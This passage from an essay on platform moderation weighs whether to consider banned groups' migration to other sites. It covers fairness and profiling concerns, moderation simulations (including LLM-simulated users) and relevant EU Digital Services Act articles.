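Weighing effects elsewhere also makes it hard to treat like cases alike. Suppose two people post the same threat, and software predicts that one will go to Gab after a ban and the other will give up social media. Banning only the second would punish that person for being less likely to cause harm elsewhere. It would also often punish the wrong person, because many of the model's predictions about departures are mistaken. A court may consider the risk that an offender will reoffend, but that risk concerns the offender's own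 conduct, whereas a community's chances of regrouping depend on what other members do and which websites exist.

Users never agreed to such profiling either. The 753 characteristics include age, gender, personality traits and moral values, which software inferred from users' comments. The comments were public, but few users would expect a platform to estimate how neurotic they are before deciding how to punish them. European data-protection law also treats political opinions as sensitive information that companies may process only under specific exceptions, and predicting whether someone will follow r/The_Donald to another platform comes close to inferring their political opinions.

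The most intrusive information was among the least useful. Models that used only personality, moral values and demographics predicted activity with errors 64% higher than models that used only past activity. They predicted toxicity with errors 45% higher than models that used only past toxicity. A platform could probably leave out the psychological profile without losing much accuracy. Cerulli and colleagues warn against using findings from their data to automate punishment without human oversight.

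### Letting the effects guide timing and form

A platform might answer these objections by separating two decisions. It would first decide whether a post or community breaks the rules, based only on the rules and the conduct in question. It would then consider expected effects elsewhere when deciding when to act and which measure to use.

This removes most of the reward for threatening to leave, since no group can escape the rules that way. If a group set up a backup site, the platform would have a reason to act sooner. Reddit could have restricted r/The_Donald when its moderators began to advertise the new site, instead of eight months after the quarantine. A platform that considers the expected effects could also remove a group's organizers all at once, as Facebook did in 2020, close copycat groups from the first day, and warn other platforms that the group may be coming.

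Simulations support acting early. *Evaluating Moderation in Online Social Network* (2025) models toxic behaviour as an infection that spreads between users. Fewer users became toxic when the moderator intervened at lower levels of toxicity and adapted to each user, while long delays let toxicity spread. This result depends partly on the assumption that toxicity is contagious. In practice, acting earlier also means acting on weaker evidence, so q in the calculation of mistakes would rise.

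Choosing different measures for different people brings back some of the unfairness. If two people break the same rule and one gets a warning while the other loses an account, it matters little that both were judged the same way. Tessa and Tardelli's simulation deals with this by giving each measure a range of severity. On a scale from 0 to 1, a warning suits posts rated between 0.2 and 0.4, demotion those between 0.4 and 0.6, removal those between 0.6 and 0.8, and a ban anything higher. Using a measure outside its range adds a penalty equal to the square of the distance from that range. Banning the author of a post rated 0.5 therefore adds a penalty of (0.8 − 0.5)² = 0.09.

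At each step, the simulated moderator observes the platform's harmfulness, activity and engagement and chooses measures that should bring them closer to their targets. The simulation ran for 100 steps with 10,000 artificial users. The total score adds up the weighted squared distances from the three targets, so lower is better. The table omits the penalty for disproportionate measures.

| Moderator | Calm period | Surge of harmful posts |
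|---|---|---|
| No moderation | 0.46 | 1.32 |
| Removes every post above 0.7 | 0.65 | 1.26 |
| Matches each measure to the post's severity | 0.32 | 1.24 |
| Plans ahead from the platform's state | 0.08 | 0.91 |
| Reacts to current, accumulated and recent deviations | 0.06 | 0.65 |

In the calm period, removing every post above a fixed threshold scored worse than doing nothing, because the lost participation outweighed the benefit of eliminating the excess harm. The two adaptive moderators mostly used mild measures then. One never banned anyone, and the other did so only briefly at the start. During the surge, both relied mainly on removing posts.

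The scores depend on giving harm, activity and engagement equal weight, which a person who receives threats might not accept. The researchers say their work doesn't determine what platforms should pursue. They assume that effects never wear off and that warnings don't reduce activity, which favours issuing many warnings early. Real users would probably get used to repeated warnings or become annoyed.

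The simulation treats a ban as ending all the harm a user causes. It could include other platforms by adding the estimated harm there as a fourth value for the moderator to keep low. With T at 0.65, a ban would then prevent only about a third of the harm, and the moderator would have even less reason to use one. Nobody has run this version, and its results would be only as reliable as the estimate of T.

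The simulation also shows that weighing expected effects can lead to unequal treatment even without profiling. One of the adaptive moderators chose harsher measures for severe posts during the surge than in the calm period, so the same post could be treated differently from one week to the next. The penalty for disproportionate measures doesn't prevent this, because other gains can outweigh it. A platform that wanted equal treatment would have to make the ranges fixed limits and use expected effects only to choose between measures within them. It would also need a deadline for acting, since the group would go unpunished if the platform kept waiting for the right moment.

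Personalizing moderation could still be useful within such limits. *Evaluating Online Moderation Via LLM-Powered Counterfactual Simulations* (2025) uses language models to simulate users, so the same conversation can be compared with and without moderation. Personalized interventions significantly reduced toxicity in most runs. The strictest ban setting reduced toxicity more than the others but lost 45% of all content, including much that was harmless. It was barely better than chance at choosing which content to block, scoring 0.55 where chance gives 0.5. Simulated users may not react as people do. Personalizing the wording of a warning raises fewer fairness concerns than personalizing the punishment.

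### What the Digital Services Act requires

The EU's Digital Services Act has applied to platforms with users in the EU since February 2024, wherever the company is based. Several of its duties limit how a platform could take migration between platforms into account, though the Act doesn't mention migration.

Article 14 requires platforms to explain their moderation rules and tools, including any algorithms and human review, in their terms and conditions. They must apply those rules diligently, objectively and proportionately, with regard to users' fundamental rights, such as freedom of expression. The proportionality requirement leaves room to choose a milder measure. Sparing a group because it threatens to leave would be harder to reconcile with the article, since two groups that behaved the same way would then be treated differently for a reason unrelated to the rules.

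Article 23 requires platforms to warn people who frequently post manifestly illegal content and, if they continue, suspend them for a reasonable period. In deciding, platforms must consider at least the number of illegal items, their share of everything the person posted, how serious they were and, where possible, the person's intentions. The list isn't exhaustive, but it doesn't include where the person might go next.

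In the statement of reasons required by Article 17, a platform must tell the user which facts it relied on, whether it used automated means, which law or rule it applied and how to challenge the decision. If a forecast that the user would move to a fringe site had influenced the measure, the platform would probably have to disclose that. Few companies would want to tell a user that they had chosen a lighter punishment because they expected her to join Gab, which is a practical reason to use such forecasts for general policies and not for individual cases.

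Article 20 of the EU's Digital Services Act gives users at least six months to complain to the platform free of charge, and the platform may not decide complaints by automated means alone. This comes close to EFF's demand that people decide appeals. Article 21 also lets users take a dispute to an independent certified body, although its decisions don't bind either side.

Effects on other platforms fit best under the systemic risk rules in the EU's Digital Services Act. Services with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU must assess every year the serious risks that arise from their design, functioning or use. Article 34 lists the spread of illegal content and harmful effects on fundamental rights, elections, public debate, public security, public health and minors, among others. Platforms must also consider how their moderation systems influence these risks. A company could reasonably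 read this to include a foreseeable threat to public security after it bans a large extremist group, although the article mainly concerns harm people experience through the service itself.

Article 35 then requires platforms to take reasonable, proportionate and effective measures against the risks they have found. Its examples include changing moderation processes and cooperating with other platforms through codes of conduct or crisis protocols. A large platform could therefore treat a planned mass ban as a risk to manage, warning other sites in advance and recording why it chose the date. Independent auditors check compliance every year, which would make it harder for a platform to pass off a commercial decision as concern for other sites.

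The Act could also reduce the shortage of data. Article 40 lets approved researchers who study systemic risks request data from the largest platforms, which could include records of whom a platform had banned and when. But it doesn't require fringe sites below the threshold to reveal what those people did next. Companies with fewer than 50 employees and no more than €10 million in annual turnover or assets are also generally exempt from the rules on complaints, so someone who leaves a large platform for a small one may have no right to a human review there.
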